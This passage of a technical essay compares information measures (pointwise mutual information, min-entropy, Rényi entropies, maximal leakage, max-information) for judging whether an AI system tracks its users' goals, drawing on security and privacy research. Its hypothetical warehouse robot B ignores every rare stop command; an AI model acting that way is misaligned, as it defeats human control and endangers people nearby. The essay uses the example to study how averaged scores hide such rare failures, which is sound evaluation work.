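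### Using it as a safety alarm

The gardener example suggests that an evaluator could calculate the pointwise value for each case and investigate any that fall below some threshold, such as −10 bits. If A fails once in a million orders, this threshold would in theory separate every failure from every correct delivery, since failures score −19.9 bits and correct deliveries score +20.

The alarm works because A's mistakes are scattered. If A failed just as often but always by fetching the next item in the catalogue, an observer who saw the kettle would have reason to suspect that the customer wanted the item before it, and the failure would score +0.07 bits instead of −19.9. If the robot did this once in a thousand orders, each failure would score +10 bits. The score would rise with the frequency of the mistake, moving each failure further from the level that sets off the alarm.

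B's ignored stop commands score zero, so the same alarm misses them. Raising the threshold to +10 would catch them, but in a warehouse where half of all orders were for one item, correct deliveries of that item could score at most +1, so they would all set off the alarm. A better alarm compares each score with the highest possible score for its goal. The difference is −log₂ p(g|s), which is the deficit for a single case. It is 19.9 bits for each of B's ignored stop commands and almost zero for B's correct deliveries.

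That version catches B but would fail if B were slightly more consistent and responded to every stop command by fetching item 1. About half the deliveries of item 1 would then follow ignored stop commands, and the other half would follow orders for item 1. Each ignored command would have a shortfall of 0.97 bits, and each correct delivery would have a shortfall of 1.03 bits. An alarm sensitive enough to detect the ignored commands would therefore also sound for every customer who ordered item 1 and got it.

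Neither version detects C, because its swapped deliveries have the highest possible value. The alarm can even go off only when the robot is correct. If a robot with two equally popular items fetched the right one only once in a million orders, its rare correct deliveries would score −18.9 bits and its failures about +1 bit.

Pointwise mutual information measures how surprising a pairing is, not how harmful it is. The value is −19.9 bits whether A sends a hospital the wrong colour of pen or the wrong drug. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to judge separately how bad each mistake is.

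### Estimating values for rare pairs

So far the evaluator has known every probability exactly. In practice, the evaluator often has to estimate probabilities from counts, which are unreliable for rare pairs. Church and Hanks found their scores unstable for small counts and excluded every pair that occurred five times or fewer, a cut-off they called arbitrary.

Strongly negative scores were harder still to find. If two words each occur ten times in a million words, they would occur together by chance with a probability of only one in ten billion. A pair much rarer than that would never appear in a corpus of tens of millions of words, so its absence would prove very little. Because negative values are so unreliable, linguists now often replace them with zero. That is reasonable when looking for associations, but a safety alarm that did the same would miss all of A's failures.

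The problem is severe for A. Suppose an evaluator logs 100 million orders, about 95 for each item. A fails about 100 times, and it is very unlikely that any two of these failures involve the same pair of items. In one failure, a customer wanted a lamp and got a kettle. If deliveries were independent of orders, the expected number of such cases in the log would be about 95 × 95 / 100,000,000 ≈ 0.00009. The log contains one, about 11,000 times as many, so the estimated pointwise mutual information is +13.4 bits, while the true value is −19.9 bits.

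A failure that occurred once would not get a negative estimate until the log passed about 1.1 trillion orders. An evaluator would need around a billion billion orders to expect to see that particular failure once. How many samples an evaluator needs to estimate the average is a separate problem.

If the evaluator pools all wrong deliveries and assumes that A spreads them evenly over the catalogue, 100 failures are enough for a good estimate. But to do this, the evaluator must know which deliveries are wrong, and can already calculate the failure rate from that.

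Much of the error from rare counts disappears if the system reports the probability of each possible output, as many language models can. The evaluator can then read p(s|g) directly, even for outputs that never appear in the log, and has to estimate only p(s), by averaging over goals. The evaluator still has to know the user's actual goal in each case.

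## Min-entropy and the chance of one correct guess

Computer security researchers have the opposite aim to alignment researchers. They want an attacker who sees a program's output to learn as little as possible about the secrets the program handles, such as passwords. In the 2000s many of them used mutual information to measure how much a program leaks. In 2009 Geoffrey Smith argued that mutual information gives poor security guarantees, using two short programs that it ranks in the wrong order.

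### Two programs that leak a secret

Aarhus University's course slides reproduce Smith's argument. The secret G is a number with 8k binary digits, and every value is equally likely, so H(G) = 8k bits. S is the program's output.

The one-in-eight program outputs the whole secret if the secret is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs the number 1. Because the secret determines the output, the mutual information equals the entropy of the output. The output is 1 seven times in eight, which contributes ⅞ log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.17 bits. Each of the other outputs has probability 2^(−8k), and together they occur one time in eight, so they contribute ⅛ × 8k = k bits. The program therefore leaks about k + 0.17 bits.

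The last-bits program outputs the last k + 1 digits of the secret, whatever the secret is. It leaks k + 1 bits.

By this measure the last-bits program is slightly worse. For a 64-digit secret (k = 8), it leaks 9 bits, while the one-in-eight program leaks 8.17. But an attacker who sees one output of the one-in-eight program and makes one guess gets the whole secret one time in eight. The last-bits program leaves 55 digits unknown, so the same attacker's chance of success is about 1 in 36 quadrillion.

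Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, attributes the problem to averaging. The average number of bits matters to someone who uses a channel many times, but an attacker may see only one output. Fano's inequality doesn't help much either. With k = 8, it implies that the attacker fails at least 86% of the time against the one-in-eight program, where the true figure is 87.5%, and at least 84% of the time against the last-bits program, where the true figure is almost exactly 100%.

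### Vulnerability and min-entropy

Smith's remedy was to measure the chance of a correct guess directly. The vulnerability of G is the probability of its likeliest value, because someone with one guess and no other information should guess that value:

V(G) = max p(g).

After seeing the output s, the attacker should guess whichever value is now likeliest. The conditional vulnerability is the chance that this guess is right, averaged over outputs:

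V(G|S) = Σ p(s) max p(g|s), with the maximum taken over g for each s.

Taking logarithms turns these probabilities into bits. The min-entropy is H∞(G) = −log₂ V(G), the conditional min-entropy is H∞(G|S) = −log₂ V(G|S), and the min-entropy leakage is H∞(G) − H∞(G|S).

In Smith's programs, each output allows one correct guess, so V(G|S) is the number of possible outputs divided by the number of possible secrets. The leakage is therefore log₂ of the number of outputs. The one-in-eight program has 2^(8k−3) + 1 outputs, so it leaks about 8k − 3 bits and leaves about 3 bits. The last-bits program has 2^(k+1) outputs, so it leaks k + 1 bits, as before.

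| For a 64-digit secret | One-in-eight program | Last-bits program |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, in bits | 8.17 | 9 |
| Conditional entropy, in bits | 55.83 | 55 |
| Chance that one guess is right | 1 in 8 | 1 in 36 quadrillion |
| Min-entropy leakage, in bits | 61 | 9 |
| Conditional min-entropy, in bits | 3 | 55 |

The ranking is now correct, at least for an attacker with one guess. An attacker with m guesses succeeds with probability at most m times the vulnerability, so a low vulnerability also protects against a few more guesses.

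Programs with the same min-entropy leakage can still pose different threats. Smith compared the one-in-eight program with one that outputs everything except the last three digits. That program also leaks 8k − 3 bits, but its attacker always narrows the secret down to eight values without knowing which is right, so eight guesses are always enough. But if a wrong guess set off an alarm, the one-in-eight program might be more dangerous, because its attacker knows when to guess and when to wait. Smith still considered one-guess vulnerability basic enough to be useful, and the Aarhus slides call min-entropy today's consensus definition.

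### From keeping secrets to tracking goals

An AI system that has to act on someone's wishes is in a similar position to Smith's attacker. A warehouse robot that has to fetch something, for example, gets a single try. In *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010) match min-entropy to an attacker who gets a single try, and Shannon entropy, the ordinary kind, to one who can ask a series of questions of the form "is the secret in this set?"

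So it is natural to use H∞(G|S) as a new kind of deficit, and to divide the min-entropy leakage by H∞(G) to get a new tracking score. This has a real advantage. The ordinary deficit only confines the error rate of the best guess to a range, between Fano's floor and the Hellman–Raviv ceiling. The min-entropy deficit determines it exactly:

Pₑ* = 1 − 2^(−H∞(G|S)).

The two robots described earlier both scored 99.9%, but the one that confused similar items failed sixteen times as often as system A. Its min-entropy deficit is also about sixteen times as large, at 0.0145 bits compared with 0.0009. A regulator who wanted the best guess to fail at most once in a million times would need only one threshold, a min-entropy deficit of 0.00000144 bits.

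The new scores are troublingly high. When system A fails once in a million orders, its min-entropy deficit is −log₂(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.0000014 bits, about a thirtieth of its ordinary deficit of 0.0000414 bits. Min-entropy depends only on the chance that a single guess is right, so it leaves out the 20 bits needed to identify the right item after a failure.

The min-entropy tracking score is absurdly high when failures are frequent. A system that revealed a 64-bit goal in the same way as the one-in-eight program would score 61/64, or 95%, even though an observer could identify the goal only one time in eight. Its ordinary score would be 13%. A version of A that fetched a random wrong item for half its orders would also have a min-entropy score of 95%, compared with an ordinary score of 45%.

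In these examples, as in general, conditional min-entropy never exceeds conditional Shannon entropy. The surprisal of a value with probability p is log₂(1/p). Once an observer has seen a particular output, the Shannon entropy of the goal is its average surprisal, and the min-entropy is the surprisal of the most likely goal, which is the smallest. The min-entropy for that output therefore can't exceed the Shannon entropy. Conditional min-entropy averages the guessing probabilities over outputs before taking the logarithm, and the result is at most the average of the min-entropies for the individual outputs.

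Min-entropy is never larger than Shannon entropy, which makes it the cautious choice for someone guarding a secret. The remaining uncertainty protects the secret, and it is safer to underestimate that protection than to overestimate it. But for someone checking whether a system tracks a goal, the remaining uncertainty is the defect, and underestimating it is the dangerous mistake, so min-entropy is no longer the cautious choice.

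The rule applies to the uncertainty that remains, not to the information an observer gains. Suppose the user of the file assistant wants a file deleted one time in ten, and the assistant does the right thing 80% of the time for either wish. Even when the assistant deletes a file, the user is more likely to have wanted it archived. The best guess is therefore always "archive", and the min-entropy leakage is zero, while the mutual information is 0.105 bits. Min-entropy leakage excludes evidence that doesn't change the best guess, and in that respect it is the stricter measure.

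*Differential Privacy* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011) uses min-entropy to measure both the privacy and the usefulness of databases that add random noise to their answers to protect the people listed in them. The answers should leak little about those people, but the user should still be able to work out the true answer, so the paper measures usefulness by the chance that the user's best guess is right. In one example, the user asks which of six cities gave a candidate the most votes. The proposed method reports the right city with probability 2/7 and each of the others with probability 1/7, so its usefulness is 2/7. This measure treats every wrong city as equally bad, a simplification that other work removes by giving each guess its own score.

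The paper also lets the user translate a reported answer before relying on it. This is reasonable for a statistician, who can learn how the noise works and correct for it, but not for customers of system C, which swaps two items despite having a min-entropy deficit of zero.

### The Rényi family and max-entropy

Shannon entropy and min-entropy both belong to a family that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. For any order α from zero upwards, apart from 1, the Rényi entropy is

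H_α(G) = 1/(1 − α) × log₂ Σ p(g)^α.

As α approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy, and as α grows without limit, it becomes min-entropy. The larger α is, the more the entropy depends on the most likely values. At α = 0, every possible value counts equally, so H₀(G) is log₂ of the number of possible values.

*Entropic measures of quantum information* (Rubboli, Regula and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a biased die whose faces have probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. Its min-entropy is 1 bit, because a gambler who always bets on the first face wins half the time. Its Shannon entropy is about 2.1 bits. Its order-0 entropy is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, the same as a fair die's.

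Rényi entropy never rises as its order rises. Sason and Verdú prove this for conditional versions too, including one that equals the conditional min-entropy at infinite order. At order 0, that version is log₂ of the largest number of goals still possible after any single output, which is one definition of max-entropy. It can't be lower than the Shannon deficit, so it is a more cautious measure than min-entropy, which can't be higher than the deficit.

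König, Renner and Schaffner (2008), in *The operational meaning of min- and max-entropy*, give the name max-entropy to the entropy of order ½ instead. For ordinary random variables, it is

H_½(G|S) = log₂ Σ p(s) (Σ √p(g|s))²,

where the inner sum is over goals and the outer sum is over states. The square roots make small probabilities count for much more. A one-in-a-million chance, for example, has a square root of one in a thousand.

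| System | Deficit at order ∞ (min-entropy) | Order 1 (Shannon) | Order ½ | Order 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, failing in half of orders | 1 | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| A, failing once in 1,000 orders | 0.0014 | 0.031 | 10.1 | 20 |
| A, failing once in 1,000,000 orders | 0.0000014 | 0.000041 | 2.0 | 20 |
| B, ignoring a rare stop command | 0.0000014 | 0.000021 | 0.0029 | 1 |
| C, swapping two items | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

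At order 0, all 20 bits are missing for A, because whatever it delivers, there is some chance that the customer wanted any of the other items. The result would be the same if A failed once in a trillion deliveries, or if it fetched items at random. Any real machine has some tiny chance of making almost any mistake, so a regulator who required a low max-entropy of order 0 would reject every machine.

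B does much better, with a deficit of 1 bit and a score of about 95%, because after any delivery there are only two possible instructions, an order for that item or a command to stop. Max-entropy depends only on how many instructions are possible, not on what they are.

Order ½ is a compromise. It penalises A by 2 bits for failing on one order in a million, about 49,000 times the Shannon penalty, and the penalty shrinks as the failures get rarer. It is a reasonable choice for an evaluator who wants an average that is sensitive to scattered rare errors. But B's deficit at order ½ is only 0.0029 bits, so B scores 99.99% on a 20-bit goal. C has no deficit at any order, because relabelling leaves all these measures unchanged.

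### Smoothing

Small changes in probability can change Rényi entropies greatly. *Quantum And Relativistic Protocols For Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2009) gives an example, applied here to a 100-digit binary number. If all values are equally likely, the min-entropy is 100 bits. If one value instead has a probability of 2⁻²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million, and the others are equally likely, the min-entropy drops to 25 bits. The two distributions are still almost impossible to tell apart by sampling.

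Researchers deal with this by smoothing, which means ignoring a set of events whose total probability is at most some small chosen δ. They pick the set that makes min-entropy as high as possible or, when smoothing max-entropy, the set that makes it as low as possible.

This makes sense in the applications smoothing was made for. *Duality Between Smooth Min- and Max-Entropies* (2009) explains that smooth min-entropy was meant to characterise randomness extraction, which turns an imperfect secret into a uniformly random key. Smooth max-entropy was meant for information reconciliation, in which one party helps another correct a faulty copy of some data. König and colleagues describe a similar use in data compression. Suppose a value is 0 half the time and a random string of n bits otherwise. Its Shannon entropy is only about n/2 bits, but storing a single value reliably takes about n bits. If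 an engineer will accept a probability δ of losing the value, the smooth max-entropy gives the storage needed, up to a small correction.

Reconciliation is close to what an evaluator of a goal-tracking system would like to measure, which is how much more someone who knows the system's state would have to learn to be sure of the goal. But smoothing would discard the failures that matter. If δ is half of A's failure rate, the evaluator can ignore half of the possible mistakes after each delivery, and the max-entropy falls only from 20 bits to 19. If δ equals the failure rate, the evaluator can ignore all of them, and the max-entropy falls to zero. B's ignored stop commands also drop out of the measure entirely once δ reaches one in a million.

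The same thing happens beyond these examples, because smoothing must remove the cases in which the state leaves the goal in doubt to make max-entropy as low as possible. In a noisy communication channel, those cases are lost messages that all matter about equally, but in B's warehouse they are the occasions when somebody wanted the robot to stop. A grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, proposes a smooth version of min-entropy leakage that would be "less sensitive to extremely unlikely events". That is useful for most purposes, but not for detecting rare catastrophes.

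If an evaluator chose a δ well below the probability of any event they cared about, a smooth max-entropy of zero would be informative, but it would mean only that the best guess fails with probability at most δ. The unsmoothed min-entropy already gives the exact probability that the best guess fails.

### An average over outputs

Smith's measure takes the most likely goal for each output and then averages over the outputs, so improbable outputs have little effect on it, as Alvim and colleagues noted in 2011. For example, a warehouse robot might make no mistakes except that once in a million orders, at random, it delivers an empty box. Anyone who receives the empty box learns nothing about the order, so all 20 bits are missing. But the robot's min-entropy deficit is 0.0000014 bits, the same as A's.

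*Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making strong keys from noisy data such as fingerprints, stresses that the logarithm must be taken after the average. If Smith had instead calculated the min-entropy for each output and averaged the results, the one-in-eight program would again have appeared to leave 55.83 bits, because the one time in eight when it reveals everything would have been outweighed by the other seven. The reverse order is safer for the empty-box robot. Averaging the separate min-entropies gives it a deficit of 0.00002 bits, which is still tiny but about fourteen times as large as the deficit when the logarithm is taken last.

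*Fuzzy Extractors* also guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a single output leaves the attacker with at least H∞(G|S) − log₂(1/δ) bits of min-entropy. For tracking, a similar argument limits how often very uninformative outputs can occur, but not what happens when one does. If the best guess fails once in a million times on average, then outputs after which it fails at least half the time can occur at most twice in a million.

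Another version of conditional min-entropy, which cryptographers call the worst case, doesn't average over outputs. It is −log₂ of the highest probability that any goal reaches after any output. Rubboli and colleagues explain that "worst" means worst for secrecy. The measure therefore depends on the output that reveals most about the goal, which is the best case for tracking.

One of their examples uses a uniformly distributed variable and a second variable that records only whether the first equals 1. The worst-case conditional min-entropy is zero, because the observer is occasionally certain of the first variable's value. In the warehouse, this would be a robot whose state registered only whether the customer wanted item 1. Its state would not distinguish among the other 1,048,575 items, yet it would score 100% by this measure. Its mutual information with the goal would be about 0.00002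 bits, which gives an ordinary tracking score of 0.0001%.

An evaluator looking for the worst case for tracking would need to find the least informative output instead. The empty-box robot would then score 0%, no matter how rarely it delivered the box.

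## Measures that bound every outcome, goal or context

Judging a robot by its least informative output removes the average over outputs, but the tracking score still averages over goals and contexts, and it depends on how common each goal is. An evaluator can choose between an average and a worst value for each of these too.

| What varies | With an average | With a worst value |
|---|---|---|
| Output | How well do outputs identify the goal on average? | How well does the least informative output identify it? |
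| Goal | How often does the system do what people want? | How often does it do so for the goal it serves worst? |
| Context | How much goal information is there across all situations? | How much is there in the worst situation? |
| Goal distribution | How well does the system do with the expected mix of goals? | How well does it do with the least favourable mix? |

Most of the existing theory comes from privacy research, where the worst case is the one that reveals the most.

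### Maximal leakage

Min-entropy leakage depends on how likely each secret is, and it assumes that an attacker wants the whole secret. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines maximal leakage, which removes both restrictions. The attacker may want any fact that depends on the secret, such as whether a password contains a digit, and the system's designer doesn't know which one. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can multiply the attacker's chance of guessing such a fact. If the leakage is 3 bits, seeing the output makes the attacker at most eight times as likely to guess any such fact correctly.

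They proved that this has a simple formula. For goals and states, it is

L(G→S) = log₂ Σ max p(s|g),

where the sum is over states and the maximum is over goals, for each state separately. The probabilities p(g) don't appear, so the leakage is the same however often each goal occurs, as long as it can occur.

Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can be many times larger. If a channel flips 49% of the binary digits it carries, and zeros and ones are equally common, the mutual information is 0.00029 bits per digit and the maximal leakage is 0.029 bits, about a hundred times as much.

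System B's mutual information score is high only because stop commands are rare. Maximal leakage doesn't depend on p(g), but B's is also close to the maximum, at 20 bits out of a possible 20.0000014. Each of the million or so items adds 1 to the sum, because B always fetches an item when someone orders it, and the stop command adds nothing. The leakage would still be 20 bits if half of all instructions were stop commands.

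Maximal leakage also doesn't measure whether the information leads to the right action. Issa and colleagues describe a scheme that sends a string of n random binary digits either unchanged or with every digit reversed, depending on a coin toss. On average half the digits are wrong, as they would be in a blind guess, so the scheme looks perfectly secure to a designer who counts wrong digits. But an attacker needs at most two guesses to find the whole string, and the maximal leakage is n − 1 bits. Suppose an assistant's user has 20 independent yes-or-no preferences, and the assistant follows all of them half the time and does the opposite on every one the other half. Its maximal leakage and mutual information are both 19 bits out of 20, or 95%. Counting errors misled the designer about security, but it would warn this user much better than the 95% score does, because it shows that the assistant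 gets half the preferences wrong on average.

Issa and colleagues assume that the designer will tolerate an output that reveals the secret if that output is rare enough, so maximal leakage still averages over outputs.

### Leakage from a single output

*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) argues that this average may be too weak where privacy is critical, as in healthcare. The paper compares two channels, called "uneven" and "even" here, that each turn one of three equally likely secrets into one of three outputs. In the table, the secret is a goal, and the first three rows give the probability of each output for each goal.

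| | Uneven: output 1 | Uneven: output 2 | Uneven: output 3 | Even: output 1 | Even: output 2 | Even: output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Goal 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Goal 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| How often the output occurs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Leakage from the output, in bits | 1 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
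| Chance that the best guess is right | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

For both channels, the largest probabilities for the three outputs add up to 2, so the maximal leakage is 1 bit. But output 3 of the uneven channel reveals the goal with certainty, and no output of the even channel does.

The leakage row shows pointwise maximal leakage, which is the highest pointwise mutual information between the output and any goal:

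ℓ(G→s) = max i(g;s), with the maximum taken over g.

It has a separate value for each output, so a designer can choose how strictly to limit it. Saeidian and colleagues define three kinds of guarantee:

- **Always:** every output that can occur leaks at most k bits.
- **With probability 1 − δ:** outputs that leak more than k bits occur with a total probability of at most δ.
- **In expectation:** the average of 2^ℓ is at most 2^k, which is the same as a maximal leakage of at most k bits.

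The even channel meets all three guarantees with k = 1. The uneven channel also meets the guarantee in expectation with k = 1, and the probabilistic guarantee with the same k if δ is at least 1/6. It needs k = 1.58 to meet the guarantee that always holds.

If a system is meant to track a goal, output 3 is the best of the uneven channel's outputs. The worst is output 2, after which the best guess is wrong half the time. None of the three guarantees rules out an output like that, because they all set an upper limit on how much an output can reveal. The clearest example is the robot that occasionally delivers an empty box, since the empty box reveals nothing about the order and so meets any limit on leakage.

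### Floors for goal tracking

Goal tracking requires a lower bound on the least informative case, and privacy research has a bound somewhat like this. In their later work on information density, Saeidian and colleagues define pointwise maximal cost, which measures how far an output can lower the probability of any possible secret. Limiting it to k bits is the same as requiring i(g;s) ≥ −k for every pair of secret and output.

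However, using this floor to measure tracking would favor robots that know nothing about their orders. When a perfect warehouse robot delivers a lamp, the delivery rules out the other 1,048,575 items as the one ordered, so the robot's penalty is infinite. The penalty is zero only if a robot's deliveries are unrelated to its orders. A floor for tracking should therefore apply to the person's actual goal, not to every goal they might have had.

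The evaluator finds the **worst output**, the one after which the best guess at the goal is least likely to be right. For the robot with the empty box, that guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The chance is 99.9999% for systems A and B, because neither has an output much less informative than the others, and 100% for C.

**The worst-goal measure** is the lowest rate, across all goals, at which the robot does what it's asked. B never stops when told to, so its lowest rate is 0%. A's rate is 99.9999% for every item, because its failures depend on the context, not the item. C's lowest rate is 0%, because customers who order either of the swapped items never get it. However, an evaluator who asked only whether an observer could identify the order would put C's rate at 100%.

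This floor also covers the worst distribution of goals. The success rate for any mix of goals is a weighted average of the rates for the separate goals, so it can't be below the lowest rate, and it equals that rate if everyone has the goal with the lowest rate. Taking the minimum over all mixes doesn't work for mutual information. If everyone has the same goal, there is no uncertainty about the goal for the system's behaviour to remove, so the minimum is zero for every system, including a perfect one.

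An evaluator who wants an information measure for each goal can instead average that goal's pointwise values, which are all zero for B's stop command.

**The worst context.** The evaluator calculates I(G;S|X=x), the mutual information within a single context x, and looks for the lowest value. In one of A's bad contexts, the delivery reveals only which item the customer didn't want. This is log₂(M/(M−1)) ≈ 0.0000014 bits out of a possible 20, for a score of 0.000007%. The score is the same whether one in a thousand of A's contexts is bad or one in a trillion.

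B behaves the same way in every context, so if the mix of instructions is also the same, its score in the worst context equals its average, 99.99989%. Suppose instead that half of all instructions during a fire are stop commands and the rest are orders for random items. The goal then has 11 bits of entropy. B's deliveries carry 10 of those bits, because the observer is unsure only whether the instruction was to stop. B would therefore score 91% during a fire despite ignoring every stop command.

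| Floor | A, failing once in 1,000,000 orders | B, ignoring a rare stop command | C, swapping two items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct guess after the worst output | 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 100% |
| Chance of a correct guess for the worst goal | 99.9999% | 0% | 100% |
| Chance of doing what was asked, for the worst goal | 99.9999% | 0% | 0% |
| Tracking score in the worst context, with the usual mix of goals | 0.000007% | 99.99989% | 100% |
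| Chance of doing what was asked, for the worst goal in the worst context | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the measure in the last row reveals the failures of all three systems. It is a success rate, not an information measure, and it isn't averaged over goals or contexts. To use it, someone has to decide in advance what counts as doing what was asked.

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one context. If contexts are days of the week, A's failures are spread evenly over them, and each day scores 99.99979%. If each context is a single order, it contains only one goal, so there is no uncertainty left to measure. To calculate I(G;S|X=x) for a very specific context, the evaluator needs to know what the robot would have fetched in the same circumstances if the customer had wanted something else. The evaluator can learn this from a simulation but not from a log of past orders.

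### How weakly an average limits rare errors

A result from learning theory shows how weakly a good average can protect against serious failures, which matters when an evaluator can't check every goal and context. The result concerns a setting where low mutual information is desirable.

A program that learns a rule from examples should do about as well on new cases as on the examples. It may not if the rule depends too heavily on the particular examples it saw. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, studied programs whose learned rule carries at most d bits of mutual information about their m examples. Let the gap be the difference between the rule's error rate on the examples and its true error rate. They proved that

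P(gap > η) < (d + 1)/(2mη² − 1).

The bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of examples, whereas in more familiar settings the chance of a large gap shrinks exponentially. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) shows that limiting maximal leakage restores the exponential rate. Suppose a developer wants the gap to be at most 10 percentage points, and the rule carries 1 bit by whichever measure the developer uses.

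| Acceptable chance of a larger gap | Examples required, using mutual information | Examples required, using maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 100 million | about 760 |

The difference comes from how much the probability of a rare event can rise under each measure. Suppose that, for any fixed rule, a misleading set of examples would have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the rule is instead chosen using the examples and has 1 bit of mutual information with them, Bassily and colleagues' argument shows only that the probability of a misleading result is at most (1 + 1)/100, or one in 50. If the maximal leakage is 1 bit, the probability can at most double, to 2⁻⁹⁹. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) gives a simplified proof of the maximal leakage limit.

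Bassily and colleagues also proved that the weak dependence on the number of examples is unavoidable. They constructed a program that learns to label items when the correct label is always 1. The program starts with a long list of sets, each containing at most half of all the items. If its m examples all lie in one of these sets, it outputs a rule that labels every item in that set 1 and every other item 0. Otherwise, it outputs a rule that correctly labels every item 1.

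The program never makes a mistake on its m examples, but with a probability between 1/m and 4/m, it outputs a rule that is wrong about at least half of all items. When this happens, the choice of set reveals roughly m bits about the examples. It happens only about once in m runs, so the mutual information, which is an average over runs, is a small constant. With 1,000 examples, it is at most about 4 bits, even though the program fails badly at least once in a thousand runs on average.

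Mutual information hides the failure because it multiplies the large amount of information in the rare case by that case's small probability. A high tracking score can hide a failure in the same way, but there the rare case has too little information rather than too much.

Max-information is the highest pointwise mutual information of any pairing that can occur, however improbable the pairing is. It is also the highest pointwise maximal leakage of any output. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to deal with analysts who test many ideas on the same reserved data, choosing each test after seeing earlier results. They risk fitting the quirks of that data. If max-information is k bits, no event is more than 2^k times as likely as it would be if the results were independent of the data. For the program with 1,000 examples,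 max-information is at least 1,000 bits, so it reveals the failure that mutual information misses.

For goal tracking, max-information has the same drawback as the other measures of leakage, because one good case is enough to make it high. The robot that recognises only orders for item 1 reaches 20 bits.

### Are worst-case measures too strict?

A common objection to worst-case measures is that no real system could satisfy them. One such measure in information theory is the zero-error capacity of a channel, which Claude Shannon defined in 1956. Ordinary capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry messages with an arbitrarily small probability of error, while zero-error capacity is the highest rate at which errors are impossible.

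A channel can confuse two messages if both could produce the same output. System A can confuse any two orders, because a customer who wanted a lamp and one who wanted a chair could both receive a kettle by mistake. Its zero-error capacity is therefore zero, although its ordinary capacity is 19.99996 bits. Like the max-entropy of order 0, the zero-error capacity would be the same however rarely A failed.

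B's zero-error capacity is 20 bits because B never confuses two items with each other, and engineers who want error-free communication can leave out any message that causes confusion. Here they would leave out the stop command, so zero-error capacity is too lenient about B, as well as too strict about A.

Saeidian and colleagues similarly criticize some privacy measures as too strict. They describe a channel with n possible secrets and n outputs, in which the first secret never produces the first output and the other probabilities are almost equal. With a thousand secrets, no output leaks more than 0.0015 bits. But under three established measures, including local differential privacy, the channel counts as no more private than one that reveals every secret, because one of its probabilities is zero. Maximal leakage can also be too strict. Grosse and colleagues note that it can be infinite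 even in an ordinary setting, such as adding bell-curve noise to data that follow a bell curve.

The usual reply is a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, which lies between the average and the worst case. Saeidian and colleagues introduced theirs because a guarantee that always holds may be too restrictive in practice. For tracking, such a guarantee could require a score of at least 99% in all but a fraction δ of contexts. If A failed in one context in a million, it would pass when δ was one in a million but not when δ was one in a billion.

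The ordinary tracking score implies a weak guarantee of this kind. Suppose a robot with 20-bit goals scores 99.9%, and the mix of orders is the same in every context. The average deficit is then 0.02 bits, so at most one context in 500 can be missing 10 bits or more. Any larger share would push the average above 0.02. A robot could reach this limit by fetching a random item from the right group of 1,024 in one context in 500 and making no mistakes in the others. An evaluator who wants a stronger guarantee has to look at how the deficit varies between contexts.

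Merging outputs can break a probabilistic guarantee on leakage. In one of Saeidian and colleagues' examples, two rare outputs with a total probability of 1/6 reveal a secret completely, and all the others leak only 0.26 bits. A limit of 0.26 bits therefore holds with probability 5/6. Merging each rare output with a common one leaves two outputs that both leak 0.42 bits, so the limit never holds. The merging adds no information, but it spreads the rare leaks over every output. Saeidian and colleagues therefore propose limiting the leakage from every combination of outputs with a total probability of at least δ, a guarantee that still holds after any merging.

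Grouping contexts can cause the same problem. If A fails in one context in a thousand, it scores 100% in each of the other 999. But if an evaluator divides the contexts into large groups with equal shares of contexts where A fails, every group scores 99.84%, and it would be false to claim that A scores 100% in 99.9% of the groups.

Small allowances can also add up across records. A program is differentially private if replacing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor, plus a small extra probability. In *From Privacy to Generalization*, Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026) proved that this implies no finite limit on a version of max-information that makes an allowance for rare events, if that allowance is smaller than the extra probability multiplied by the number of records. An extra probability of one in a billion looks extremely strict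 for each person, but for a dataset of a million records, differential privacy alone can't limit this measure unless the allowance is at least one in a thousand.

If δ is one in a million and applies to all instructions together, it can still cover every stop command that B ignores, as it does with smoothing. The evaluator can prevent this by applying δ separately to each goal, so that whatever the goal, the robot must do what it's asked in all but a fraction δ of contexts. With the same δ, A then passes, while B fails on the stop command and C fails on the two items it swaps. This measure combines a worst value over goals with a probabilistic guarantee over contexts. It doesn't require A to be perfect, but it still protects only goals on the evaluator's list.

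## When rare failures dominate the harm

Giving every goal the same allowance for failure protects the stop command no better than it protects an order for a lamp. Most warehouse owners would accept a few lost lamps but no ignored stop commands. To account for that difference, an evaluator has to know how much harm each failure does, and none of the measures so far includes this information.

### Bits and harm

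Security researchers have the same difficulty when they measure leaked secrets in bits. Alvim, Scedrov and Schneider (2014), in *When Not All Bits Are Equal*, give the example of a bank record that contains a ten-digit pincode and a ten-digit telephone number. Each takes about 33 bits, but a thief can do far more with the pincode. The number of bits can also differ when the harm is the same. They estimate that a house's location takes 129 bits as a postal address and 69 bits as GPS coordinates, although a burglar could find the house with either. They propose assigning a worth to each piece of information according to the damage its disclosure would do.

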